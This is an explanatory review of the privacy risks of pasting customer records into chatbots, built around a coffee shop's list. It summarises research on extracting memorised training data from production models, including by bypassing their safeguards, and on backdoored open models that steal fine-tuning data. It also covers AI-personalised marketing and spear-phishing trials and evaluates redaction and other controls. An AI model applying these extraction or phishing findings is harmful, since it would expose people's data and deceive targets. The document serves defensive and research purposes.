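*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) was the first large demonstration of such extraction. The researchers generated 600,000 text samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on public web pages, and selected 1,800 that looked likely to be memorised. Of these, 604 were copies of training text. Forty-six contained people's names in text other than news stories, and 32 contained contact details. Some of the memorised strings appeared in only one training document, though often several times within it.

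Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). When they made it abandon its usual conversational behaviour, it produced training data about 150 times as often. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for roughly $200 in fees, and confirmed them by matching them against a large collection of web text. Memorised personal details appeared in 16.9 per cent of the outputs they tested.

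That experiment showed that a commercial chatbot could reveal real people's details to a stranger. But the researchers confirmed the chatbot's output by matching it against text on the public web, so they could not have confirmed a private chat if the model had repeated one.

More recent work shows that commercial models still store long passages. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four chatbot models that newer versions have since replaced. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 without having to bypass safeguards. They recovered only 4 per cent from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue.

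Safeguards therefore don't remove what a model has memorised, and they differ greatly between companies. However, a famous novel is very different from Maria's row, because the web contains many copies and quotations of it and an attacker knows how it begins.

The closest experiments on personal data involve further training. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) examines how models memorise details such as email addresses as training continues. Adding more people's details increased the memorisation of other people's by up to 7.5 times. Some addresses that the model hadn't appeared to memorise became extractable after it trained on similar-looking ones. A test immediately after training on the shop's list might therefore miss a leak that further training on other shops' lists would cause.

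In another fine-tuning experiment, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether a dishonest developer could steal data by planting a hidden behaviour in a free model before releasing it. When another company fine-tuned that model on its own data, the developer could recover, word for word, up to 76.3 per cent of 5,000 queries from the fine-tuning set. This risk applies to companies that fine-tune a model from an unknown source on customer correspondence, but not to someone who pastes a list into ChatGPT.

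Other results suggest that the risk is low in ordinary use. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found no personal information in the outputs that its tests classified as memorised. In the New York Times case, OpenAI's expert found very few verbatim outputs in the sample of users' chats. Both results come from companies that stand to benefit from low numbers, and neither test involved a search for customer lists.

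### Whether pasted data "will come out in someone else's answer"

Employers often warn staff that anything they paste into a chatbot will come out in someone else's answer. For this to happen to Maria's row, several things would have to be true:

| Condition | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The provider may train on the chat | True of many consumer accounts by default, but not of business accounts |
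| The row gets through selection and filtering | Possible, but providers don't publish enough detail to tell |
| The model memorises the row | Shown for repeated text and small fine-tuning sets; much less likely for a single paste |
| Another user's request brings it out | Shown for web text and books, mostly under deliberate attack |
| The reader can tell that it is real | Hard without another copy to compare |

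Filters can miss sensitive text. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, found 221,303 working login credentials in public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. Credentials have regular formats, so they should be easier to detect than a remark about someone's surgery. The scan covered public datasets, not chats, and didn't test whether any model repeats the credentials.

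An apparent leak may not come from memorised data, a possibility that gets little attention. If a stranger asked a chatbot for Maria Keller's email address, a model not trained on her record could still answer "maria.keller@example.com", because many addresses follow that pattern. To prove memorisation, a researcher would need to show that a model trained on her record produces the address more often than an otherwise identical model trained without it. Her late delivery in March would be much better evidence than her address, because it can't be predicted from her name.

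There is no known published case of a customer record pasted into a major chatbot resurfacing in another user's answer. In January 2023 an Amazon lawyer warned colleagues not to give ChatGPT confidential information, saying that its output had already closely resembled internal material. The model could have picked up similar text from public sources, and nobody outside Amazon could check the claim. That same year, Samsung employees disclosed source code to OpenAI by pasting it into ChatGPT, but there is no public evidence that the code reached another user.

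The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab built a smaller chatbot, Lee Luda, from private messages that users of its other apps had uploaded. Soon after the chatbot launched in December 2020, users noticed real names and addresses in its replies, and the country's privacy regulator fined the company in 2021. Lee Luda selected its replies from a database of about 100 million sentences, so this was closer to a leak of stored messages than to a model reproducing memorised training data.

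The employers' warning is therefore wrong if "will" means that resurfacing is likely, but it is reasonable to warn staff that they can't rule it out on an account with training switched on.

### The two routes compared

Anyone who obtains the stored chat gets up to 2,000 rows in order, with the staff notes beside the names, and can read them without any skill in AI. Someone attacking the model would probably recover fragments at best and wouldn't know which shop they came from. Stored chats have also leaked repeatedly under ordinary conditions, whereas the experiments on models used web pages, books and datasets that researchers had chosen.

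Leaks from the model are still a concern, mainly because they would be harder to notice and repair than leaks of stored chats. A company can close an open storage bucket in minutes, but it can't easily remove one customer's data from a finished model. Larger models also memorise more, and providers train on far more chats than they did in 2023, so cases may emerge even though none are known so far.

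A provider could settle much of this by adding invented customer records to the chats it trains on, some once and others many times, and then trying to extract them from the finished model. No major provider is known to have published such a test on consumer chats. Outsiders could paste invented records into accounts with training switched on and question later models about them, much as Dragos did with its keys. If they couldn't extract the records, they wouldn't know whether the model had failed to memorise them or the provider had never trained on them.

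## Trials of personalised email in marketing and phishing

Pasting whole customer records into a chatbot exposes far more data than asking for a template, so it makes business sense only if the extra detail produces better emails. Under the legal duty of data minimisation, the shop also can't claim to need Maria's birthday if including it doesn't improve the email.

A personalised email might do better than a standard one because it is better written, advertises a product that suits the customer, or mentions a personal detail such as their name. Many trials change all of these at once, so they can show that AI-written messages work, but not which columns of a customer list the AI needed.

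### Names in subject lines

The best-known test of personal detail in marketing email, which did not involve a language model, compared emails with the recipient's name in the subject line to emails without it. Chicago Booth's *Open This, [NAME]! Why Personalized Email Subject Lines Work* describes the experiments, which Navdeep Sahni, Christian Wheeler and Pradeep Chintagunta ran with an online test-preparation company, the South American marketplace MercadoLibre and Stanford University.

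In the main experiment, the name raised the share of recipients who opened the email from 9.05 to 10.80 per cent. The share who became sales leads rose from 0.39 to 0.51 per cent, and the share who unsubscribed fell from 1.2 to 1.0 per cent. On a list of 2,000 customers, that would mean about 35 more opened emails, two more leads and four fewer unsubscribes. A name gives no information about the product, so the researchers concluded that it probably makes people pay more attention to the rest of the message.

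Those data are from 2014, and the effect may have worn off since. Two German-language experiments published in 2023 tried to reproduce it. When an alumni club put students' first names in the subject line, slightly fewer students opened the email, though the difference could be due to chance. When a start-up wrote to local and regional politicians using "Mr" or "Ms" and their surname, opens rose by 11.8 per cent. First names may have stopped working because so many marketers use them, but students and politicians may also react differently.

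The trial that emailed politicians is the closest of these to cold sales email, although it invited them to take a survey rather than buy something. No published randomised trial seems to have measured sales from AI-personalised cold email.

These experiments are a reason to put the name in Maria's email, but not to give it to the chatbot, because mail-merge software can insert it.

### Recommendations and push messages

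Mercari, a Japanese marketplace where people sell to each other, tested AI-written subject lines on more than a million users who had recently stopped opening its app (Jobson, Shukla and colleagues, 2025, *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles*). Every user received an email with items chosen by Mercari's recommendation system. Half received a subject line from a fixed template that named the first recommended item, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote one for the other half around a theme that suited the items.

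Over one week, the AI-written subject lines raised the tap rate on items in the email by 24 per cent. The open rate rose by only 0.46 per cent, which could be chance, and the share of targeted users who bought something didn't change measurably. Jobson and colleagues suggest that the new subject lines gave people a clearer idea of what was inside. If so, the subject lines may have attracted readers who were more interested in the items without attracting many more readers overall.

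Both groups received personal recommendations, so the trial measured the value of better writing, not of purchase history. GPT-4o mini wrote relevant subject lines from item names and search terms, and customers' names and addresses were apparently unnecessary. The item names still caused some problems, because staff who checked 1,000 sample subject lines found awkward combinations and sensitive items. The company then added a filter for sensitive words.

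A larger trial used push messages, the notifications that apps send to phones. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analysed seven experiments that a large international shopping platform ran in 2023 and 2024. The push-message experiment covered 13.7 million customers on one day. The control group received messages from a stock of about 2,000, mostly written by staff. About 40 per cent of the treatment group received one of 2.7 million AI-written variants, and the rest received messages written by people.

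In the treatment group, clicks rose by 3.1 per cent and the share of customers who bought something rose by 3.0 per cent. Sales rose by 1.6 per cent, but this could be due to chance. Only 0.16 per cent of customers bought anything without the treatment, so the increase amounts to about five extra buyers per 100,000 customers. At that rate, the coffee shop would gain one extra buyer for every ten mailings to its 2,000 customers. If all of them received AI-written messages and the effect grew in proportion, it would gain one for every four mailings. An email from a small shop may well sell more than a phone notification, but a 3 per cent gain adds few buyers when the list is short.

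Across the platform's experiments, AI had a larger effect on customers who had bought less in the previous month. Fang and colleagues suggest that inexperienced customers find it harder to search for and judge products, so better information helps them more. The platform had fewer recent purchases to draw on for these customers, so a detailed purchase history is less likely to explain the gain. However, the AI messages differed from the staff's in wording, variety and fit to the customer, so the trial can't separate the effects of these differences.

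In another of the seven experiments, the platform used AI to rewrite product titles for Google ads, but sales didn't improve. The researchers think the model left out words that shoppers search for. One of them worked for the platform and two others were consultants to it, but they published this result along with the positive ones.

### Separating the writing from the personal detail

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared ads by AI with ads by people. In the first study, 400 participants saw ads tailored to one of two personality traits: openness to new experience or neuroticism (a tendency to worry). Participants preferred the AI's ads 51.1 per cent of the time and the human experts' ads 48.9 per cent, a statistical tie. In the second study, 800 people compared ads that used general methods of persuasion, such as citing an authority or saying that many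 others had bought the product. They chose the AI's ads 59.1 per cent of the time.

The two studies used different ads, and those in the second also contained images, so the results don't establish that AI is better at general persuasion than at personalisation. The figures also compare AI writers with human writers, whereas a test of whether personality data help would have to compare tailored and untailored ads by the same writer.

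Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) make that comparison in the donation experiments reported in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*. Each participant read six short appeals for cancer charities, three written by people and three by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Each set of three included one general appeal, one tailored to the participant's age group, gender, political leaning and religiosity, and one tailored to somebody quite different. Participants could then keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

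| | First experiment (658 people) | Second experiment (642 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written appeals | 14.2% of the bonus each | 13.3% |
| Human-written appeals | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| Tailored compared with general | No clear difference | 13.7% against 11.1% |
| Tailored to the wrong person | Less than the correctly tailored appeals | 11.0% |

Who wrote the appeal made a difference in both experiments, but correct tailoring helped only in the second. The amounts were tiny, since 2.6 per cent of the bonus is about a quarter of a cent. Participants also rated how persuasive each appeal was on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, the AI's general appeals scored 4.94, its correctly tailored ones 4.93 and those tailored to the wrong person 4.55. Correct tailoring added nothing to these ratings, apparently because the AI's general appeals were already good enough, but incorrect tailoring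 clearly lowered them.

The writers wrote for 24 groups, such as older, religious, right-leaning men, without receiving any individual's record. The researchers then matched each participant to a group. A shop could likewise ask a chatbot to write for its customer groups without giving it any customer's record.

Research on political persuasion is similarly mixed. Argyle and colleagues, as summarised by Meguellati and colleagues, found that personalised AI messages were only modestly more persuasive than a good general message. In a comparison with political campaign professionals, Hackenburg and colleagues found that matching messages to the audience made them little more persuasive on average. But Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in about two-thirds of debates when it had demographic information about the person it was trying to persuade. That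 figure reflects both the effect of the information and any advantage GPT-4 already had over its opponent.

### Phishing trials with real recipients

Researchers have tested personal detail more directly in phishing than in marketing. In the largest trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 university employees as part of security training. About 10.0 per cent of employees clicked the link in an AI-written email based on public information about them, compared with 3.7 per cent for a general AI-written email and 4.1 per cent for a general email written by a person.

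The researchers conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, gives a factor of 2.4, which matches the comparison with the human-written email. Both figures are probably too high, because the personalised emails went only to employees with public information online, while most of the general emails went to employees with none.

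The trial also sent general emails to about 600 employees who did have public information about them. On average, roughly 6.8 per cent of this group clicked the general AI-written email and 4.9 per cent clicked the human-written one. Of the personalised AI emails that were delivered, 10.4 per cent were clicked, which is about 1.5 times the rate for the AI's general email and 2.1 times the rate for the human one. These ratios are uncertain because each comparison group had only about 300 people. The emails also had different subjects, which could account for part of the remaining gap.

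More information didn't make the emails more effective. The click rate was 12.7 per cent among employees with the shortest profiles, 12.1 per cent among those with medium ones and 6.3 per cent among those with the longest. Czybik and colleagues found that with long profiles, the models paraphrased more and kept less closely to the facts about the person. This may partly explain the lower click rate, though the share of profile words that appeared in the email was almost the same in all three groups. People with long public profiles may also be harder to fool with a personal email.

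A human expert who had the same kind of information got 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, more than twice the AI's rate. Choosing the right detail may therefore matter more than having many. The AI emails came from fairly small models that the researchers ran themselves, so a leading chatbot of 2026 might make better use of a long profile.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* also found that models use few of the details they receive. The profiles, built from social media, contained an average of eight or nine names, places and similar items, but the emails included only one or two details specific to the person. The models invented most of the other details in the emails.

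*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a smaller trial with 101 participants. In the control group, 12 per cent clicked a link, compared with 54 per cent for emails by human experts, 54 per cent for fully automated AI emails and 56 per cent for AI emails that a person had checked. An earlier account, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), adds that the human experts had only partly personalised their emails, using a project meant to appeal to many different research interests. This broad approach worked as well as the AI's individual one. With about 25 people in each group, a single click changes the rate by four percentage points.

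In phishing, good AI writing doesn't seem to work better than good human writing. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), based on a trial with roughly 9,000 university employees, found that AI-written and human-written emails performed similarly. AI appeals to criminals mainly because it saves them work.

### Which details make a message convincing

In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues came closest to testing personal details one at a time. They asked 180 American workers to judge simulated phishing emails that an AI had written about their own jobs. The most basic emails mentioned only the workplace. Others added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a colleague's name and a shared project.

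| Information in the email | How convincing, out of 100 | Said they would click |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Plus responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Plus colleague and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The gain from adding the name and job title is small enough that it could be due to chance. Emails with all the information did clearly better than the basic ones, but each version kept the details from the previous one, so the study can't show the effect of the colleague's name alone.

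Wrong details made people suspicious. One participant dismissed an email about lesson plans because they didn't write any. When participants explained their judgments, they described personal relevance as convincing 220 times and as unconvincing 109 times. The unconvincing cases usually involved a wrong or vague detail. In an experiment for a thesis by Maroni (2026), a correct name kept the email credible, but a relevant topic did more to make people respond.

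In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, other language models rated the AI-written emails as far more personalised than real phishing emails. Two people checked a sample of 150 emails and agreed with almost 98 per cent of the models' labels, so the ratings are probably sound.

The same researchers also asked 70 people to rate how suspicious emails seemed on a five-point scale. The AI-written phishing emails scored 2.75 and real phishing emails scored 4.44. Participants who saw the AI-written emails rated genuine office emails slightly more suspicious than the AI-written ones, at 3.11. None of the participants was the intended target, so they couldn't notice a wrong detail as the lesson-plan participant did.

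The researchers' own scores cast doubt on their view that the AI emails did better mainly because of social-media details and not because of fluent writing. The judges found natural language in nearly all the AI emails but in only 51 per cent of the real ones, so the real emails were also much worse written.

### Why personal detail seems to help phishing more

The table includes only comparisons that reveal something about the source of the gain.

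| Trial | Sample | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in subject line | Millions of people across several experiments | Name or no name | Opens up 20% in the main experiment |
| Mercari emails | Over 1 million users | AI or template subject line | Item taps up 24%, no clear change in buyers |
| Push messages | 13.7 million customers | Some AI messages or staff messages only | Buyers up 3% |
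| Donations, second experiment | 642 people | Tailored or general appeal | 13.7% or 11.1% of the bonus |
| University phishing | About 3,600 employees with public information | Personalised or general AI email | 10.4% or 6.8% clicked |
| Phishing survey | 180 workers | Most or least workplace detail | 43% or 32% said they would click |

Much of the difference between the marketing and phishing results comes from the outcome each trial measured. A click may be enough for a criminal to start an attack, but a shop needs people to buy something. Because clicking is free, more clicks don't necessarily lead to more purchases. Mercari's trial produced many more taps on items but no clear increase in buyers.

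In phishing, a criminal uses correct personal details to seem like someone the victim trusts. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* cites an experiment from before language models in which information about people's social contacts raised the success rate from 16 to 72 per cent. Maria already knows the coffee shop and expects it to know what she bought, so mentioning her purchase gives her no new reason to trust it. Mentioning the late delivery in March might add little to an honest newsletter but make a fraudulent email offering a refund much more convincing.

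Ratings make the gains look more certain than they are. In the survey, participants said they would click in 43 per cent of responses to the most detailed emails, while about 10 per cent of university employees clicked a personalised AI email. The people and emails were different, but the survey's participants also knew that every message was fake and risked nothing by their answer. A marketer who asks customers which of two emails they prefer would have a similar problem.

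### Which columns help the model

Of the five columns in the shop's list, the last purchase is the easiest to justify giving to the chatbot. Mercari's model had to be told which product it was advertising, and a message about cleaning a grinder is of little use to someone who doesn't own one. But the evidence supports sending the product and not the date, and the donation experiments suggest that writing for groups can provide some of the benefit of personalisation. None of these trials showed that a model needs a customer's full purchase history.

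The value of the staff notes is harder to judge because none of the marketing trials gave a model notes about complaints or a relative's health. The phishing survey suggests that a specific, accurate detail can make a message more convincing, but it tested details about work in emails meant to deceive. Notes also go out of date. By December, Maria's husband may have been well for months, and a wrong detail can do more harm than none. The evidence supports using at most a short preference such as "easy to clean", and even that is a guess from other settings.

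No trial tested whether a date of birth improves an AI-written email. Age group was one of four characteristics in the donation experiments, so its separate effect is unknown. The shop's mail program would need the date to send birthday offers on time, but the chatbot can write the greeting without it.

None of the trials gives the shop a reason to send the chatbot names or email addresses, which only the mail program needs.

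The shop's customer list is too short for it to run its own test, with individually written messages sent to half the customers and a template to the rest. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in opens from 9.05 to 10.80 per cent, as in the main name experiment, it would need about 4,600 people in each group, and far more to detect a change in purchases. The shop must therefore rely on other people's trials, none of which compares emails written from full customer records with a few good templates for groups of customers.

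## Tests of the controls organisations use

The trials of personalised email give the shop no good reason to send a chatbot whole customer records, so its owner might start by telling staff not to. Whether that rule works depends on what staff understand about chatbots and what they do when in a hurry.

### Rules, training and bans

The bluntest control is a ban. Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023, after finding that employees had uploaded source code to a public chatbot, and JPMorgan blocked ChatGPT too. Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *Chat First, Worry Later*, argue that bans push employees towards chatbots the company hasn't vetted. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition left nearly as much risk as a baseline policy, though such results depend heavily on how the modellers expect staff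 to react.

There is better evidence on ordinary policies. In about early 2024, Nirschl's team at the University of Regensburg surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work. OpenAI had only just begun selling business accounts to small teams, and the researchers didn't ask which version people used. Participants judged eleven statements about how ChatGPT handles data and got 36 per cent right on average, with "unsure" counted as wrong. Nine in ten believed that OpenAI's privacy policy guaranteed that personal information would be anonymised, when it only mentioned this as a possibility. Employees who believe this have little reason to remove customers' names from the records they paste.

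Of the 224 participants, 103 said their organisation had a policy on AI tools. The most common requirement was to anonymise what they entered (47 people), followed by a ban on entering personal information (43). Only 12 worked where staff had to be trained before using the tools. People with a policy knew more, but they still averaged under 40 per cent, and the standardised effect was only 0.15. Given the spread of scores, that is about five percentage points, or roughly half a question out of eleven.

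The survey can't show that the policies caused the difference, since organisations that worry about privacy may both write policies and employ people who know more about privacy. The survey also tested knowledge, not whether anyone pasted customer records. People with a policy used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks, so the rules don't seem to have discouraged them from using it, but more tasks also mean more occasions to paste customer records.

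Nirschl and colleagues recommend compulsory training with realistic exercises, but they didn't test any. Most of the organisations that reported AI-related breaches to the Danish regulator already had written guidelines. If staff know little about data handling, the rule shouldn't depend on their knowledge. Employees can follow "Never paste rows from the customer sheet, only the column headings" without having to work out whether a coffee grinder counts as personal data, as they would with "Don't enter personal data".

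### Approved accounts, warnings and blocks

The shop could instead buy a business account and tell everyone to use it. This rule is easy to follow because employees can go on working as before. It fails when an employee uses a different account, which sales and marketing staff seem to do more than most. A business account also doesn't reduce the amount of data the shop sends.

Browser extensions that monitor what staff paste can also warn them at that moment or block the message. For *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a warning panel into a copy of ChatGPT's interface. When the user pressed send, the panel listed the names, email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, social security numbers and birth dates it had found. The user could replace each one with a label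 such as "Phone number", a less precise version such as the year of birth, or a fake value. They could also ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

Ten computer-science students tried the panel, and the evidence is what they did and said, not a measured drop in disclosure. The researchers had programmed the panel to find the same kinds of detail they had planted in the tasks. Everyone used the plain chatbot first and the panel second, so practice could explain part of any change. On Maria's row, the panel would have flagged her name, email address and birthday, but not her husband's surgery.

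A block doesn't rely on the employee's judgement. Customer lists are also unusually easy to block, because a batch of fifty rows normally contains fifty email addresses. A filter that blocks any prompt with more than five addresses would stop the batch without interpreting the rest of the text. It would also block some harmless requests, such as summarising a long email thread, and employees could get around it by deleting the address column or photographing the screen with a phone.

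Security companies publish counts of what their filters stop. To know how well a filter works, a shop would also need to know how many pastes got through, but the company presumably can't count those because its filter didn't detect them.

### Logs, spot checks and the search for unapproved tools

A business account may let the employer keep a log of prompts and read some of them, but reading prompts at random is a slow way to find rare events. In the imaginary company with 18,000 prompts, 76 of which contained client data, someone who read 100 at random would have about a one in three chance of seeing at least one of the 76. They would need to read about 700 to have a 95 per cent chance. Searching the log for prompts with many email addresses would find pasted lists much faster, and random reading could then catch what the search missed.

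A log also contains a copy of whatever staff pasted. If the shop keeps prompts for a year to check them, it has a second copy of Maria's row for that year, which it must protect and eventually delete.

Logs cover only the accounts the shop knows about. Network records can show that a computer on the shop's own network visited a chatbot's website, but encryption hides what the employee sent, and traffic from an employee's phone on mobile data doesn't appear in those records. Scripts and AI agents that call a model directly are even harder to detect. To find these, Canale and Soulis built a detector that runs hourly on Windows computers. It checks which programs connect to known AI services, what software the computer has installed and how its owner has configured it. It shows the user a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything.

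The test ran the detector five times on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and 9 ordinary workloads. The detector found every agent in most runs and raised no alarm about programs that behaved like agents but connected to some other service. Two simpler rules, based only on behaviour, flagged all of those programs. But an agent that ran on and off showed up in only about one scan in three, and the detector missed short-lived agents. A script that wrote the shop's newsletter in twenty minutes could easily finish between two scans. The detector also doesn't read content, so it can show the owner that an employee uses an AI tool but not that the tool received the customer list. The test did not measure whether the notice changes what people do.

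### How redaction works

Redaction is meant to let employees keep using the chatbot without sending it customers' identifying details. A program on the shop's side finds those details and replaces each with a placeholder before sending the text, then puts the real details back into the reply.

Finding personal details in text takes at least two methods. Regular expressions (regex) are patterns that describe the shape of a piece of text, such as characters followed by an @ sign and a domain name. They work well for email addresses and phone numbers, but no pattern fits all names. To find names, programs use named-entity recognition, in which a small language model labels each word as part of a person's name, a place, an organisation or none of these. Microsoft's free tool Presidio combines both.

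Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, add a method that needs fewer resources, which they call the known-entity rule. A business usually knows whose record it is handling, so the program can take the name from the name column and search the rest of the row for it.

Suppose the staff note in Maria's row had begun with her name and address. Before and after redaction, it would look like this:

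| | Text |
|---|---|
| On the shop's computer | Maria Keller, maria.keller@example.com. Late delivery in March, was upset. Husband home after surgery, wants machines that are easy to clean. |
| Sent to the chatbot | PERSON_1, EMAIL_1. Late delivery in March, was upset. Husband home after surgery, wants machines that are easy to clean. |

The program keeps a table that matches PERSON_1 to Maria Keller. A repeated name gets the same placeholder, so the chatbot can link both mentions to one person. This is more useful than blacking out every name the same way. In Yashwant's system, however, a full name and the first name alone get different numbers, so "Maria Keller" and "Maria" would look like two people.

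When the reply arrives, the program replaces each placeholder with the original, but only if the match is exact. If the chatbot writes "Person 1" instead of PERSON_1, the program won't replace it, and Maria will get an email that begins "Dear Person 1" unless somebody checks it first.

In the example, the provider still receives the most sensitive fact in the row, "husband home after surgery", because redaction looks for names and fixed patterns and the phrase contains neither.

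### What redaction misses

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) tested redaction on 1,300 synthetic prompts with every sensitive detail marked. The 500 prompts most like customer records were ordinary prose full of names, addresses and numbers. When these were redacted using both pattern matching and name recognition, 7.0 per cent of the sensitive details remained whole in the outgoing text, and 15.3 per cent remained whole or in part (a fragment of at least four characters). With pattern matching alone, 81.2 per cent remained whole or in part.

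The failure rate varied by type of data. No email addresses or phone numbers got through, but 6.0 per cent of postal addresses did, along with 12.3 per cent of people's names and 25.9 per cent of organisations' names. Employee numbers got through 79.8 per cent of the time until the researchers added a pattern for them, after which none did. A shop with its own format for customer numbers would also need to add a pattern.

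A further 200 prompts identified someone without naming them, as in "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor". In a sample of 20, a judge model judged that 95 per cent identified the person, both before and after redaction. The researchers then had a local model rephrase the prompts to hide the identity, and the share rose to 100 per cent. These figures are rough because the sample and the judge model were small, but the explanation for the failure is convincing. The prompts were about the relationships between people, so the local model couldn't remove those relationships and still ask the question.

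Yashwant and colleagues got much better results in November 2026 with 100 synthetic résumés containing 900 personal details. Patterns and the known-entity rule caught 88.9 per cent, missing only the 100 names of referees, which the system could not have known in advance. Presidio caught everything, as did two lighter systems that used a language model only to find names. The lightest added about 13 milliseconds to a request that typically took nine seconds, so speed is no reason to leave out name recognition.

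The perfect scores probably reflect easy material. The résumés were short, all had the same layout and drew on only five referees' names. The name-recognition model was also larger than the one Agyemang's team used. Yashwant's team warns against generalising from the 100 per cent scores and expects every design to miss details in messy, real text.

Training a tool on the kind of text it will check also helps. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) describes a free tool that an organisation can run on its own hardware. After training on German emails, its models found about 94 per cent of identifiers in other emails from the same collection. The team also runs a public demonstration on a university server, and an employee who tested it with the real customer list would be disclosing that list to another outside party.

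All of these tests ask whether a program finds identifiers. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *RedacBench*, ask whether a reader could still work out the sensitive facts. They took 514 texts written by people, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and broke them down into 8,053 facts that a reader could infer. A written policy determined which facts were sensitive. They then measured two shares:

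*security* = sensitive facts removed / all sensitive facts

*utility* = other facts kept / all other facts

Masking words and phrases removed between 36 and 52 per cent of the sensitive facts, depending on which model chose what to mask. Having a model rewrite the text twice removed up to 80.9 per cent, but that version kept only 37.6 per cent of the harmless facts. A model with four billion parameters, small enough to run on many ordinary computers, came fairly close, removing 75.8 per cent of the sensitive facts and keeping 44.4 per cent of the harmless ones. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A rewrite that loses more than half of the harmless facts could well drop "easy to clean" from the shop's notes.

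| Test | Texts | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agyemang and colleagues | 500 synthetic prompts | Patterns and name recognition | 7.0% of details left whole, 15.3% whole or in part |
| Yashwant and colleagues | 100 synthetic résumés | Patterns and known names | 11.1% of details left |
| Yashwant and colleagues | Same | Name recognition added | None left |
| Saha and colleagues | German emails | Models trained on such emails | About 6% of identifiers not found |
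| Jeon and colleagues | 514 emails and essays | Masking | 48–64% of sensitive facts left |
| Jeon and colleagues | Same | Best result from two rewrites | 19.1% of sensitive facts left |

People don't agree on what a redactor should remove, which limits how well any redactor can perform. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared documents redacted by 85 people with the researchers' own labels. The participants agreed with the researchers on 89.4 per cent of the details considered sensitive everywhere, such as passwords, but on only 47.7 per cent of those whose sensitivity depends on context. A remark that a customer was upset about a late delivery would probably belong in the second group.

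The same researchers scored 35 models on 200 documents, using a scale that penalises both missed details and needless cuts. The leading commercial models, with software tools, averaged 0.71. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model made for redaction, scored 0.58, as did the best of the other small models. But if the shop uses a leading cloud model to redact the list, it has to send that model the unredacted list first.

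### What redaction does to the answers

Redacting a prompt may also make the chatbot's answer worse. Agyemang and colleagues had a small model answer the original and redacted versions of each prompt, and a judge model rated the answer to the original better 75 to 80 per cent of the time. The samples had only 20 to 50 prompts each, and the researchers don't mention putting the real details back before the judging. For an email, restoring the customer's name might remove much of the disadvantage.

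Saha and colleagues found almost no loss, but they tested sorting texts into categories, such as what a doctor wanted to achieve with a remark to a patient. A model can usually do that without the patient's name. Writing a personal message depends more on the details, so Agyemang's result is probably the better guide for the shop.

In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (September 2026), Liu, Xie and colleagues tested which sensitive details affect the quality of a model's answers. They took 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each, removed one statement at a time and had a scoring model rate the answers. When the user wanted a concrete task done, removing information about relationships lowered the score sharply, while removing health information raised it very slightly. Replacing health details with invented ones was far worse than removing them, because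 the model then worked from a false premise. But in conversations where the user wanted personal support, invented health details worked better than none.

For the newsletter, this suggests deleting the remark about surgery rather than replacing it with a milder illness. Inventing a product would be just as bad, because the email would mention an espresso machine Maria doesn't own.

Liu's team also trained a small local model to keep, remove or replace sensitive details in a prompt before it goes to the cloud, and to restore the details afterwards. In its stricter mode, 40.5 per cent of the sensitive statements still got through. The model detected only 72.7 per cent of the sensitive statements, and those it missed made up about two-thirds of the ones that got through. It detected most of the rest but left them in.

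### Whether redaction reassures more than it protects

In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue from results like these that redaction gives users a false sense of safety. Someone who sees a name replaced with PERSON_1 may assume the whole text is safe and paste details they would otherwise have left out. Of the 31 papers on protecting prompts that the researchers reviewed, more than half didn't discuss how their method could fail. All 11 publicly available tools they examined were built for general chatbot use rather than for a particular kind of task.

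Ganesh and colleagues accept that a basic redaction tool can be useful, but argue that an imperfect one is not always better than none because it may change what people are willing to share. They did not measure whether it does. Removing 85 per cent of the identifiers clearly reduces exposure if an employee would have pasted the list anyway, but the tool increases exposure if it persuades a cautious employee to paste the staff notes.

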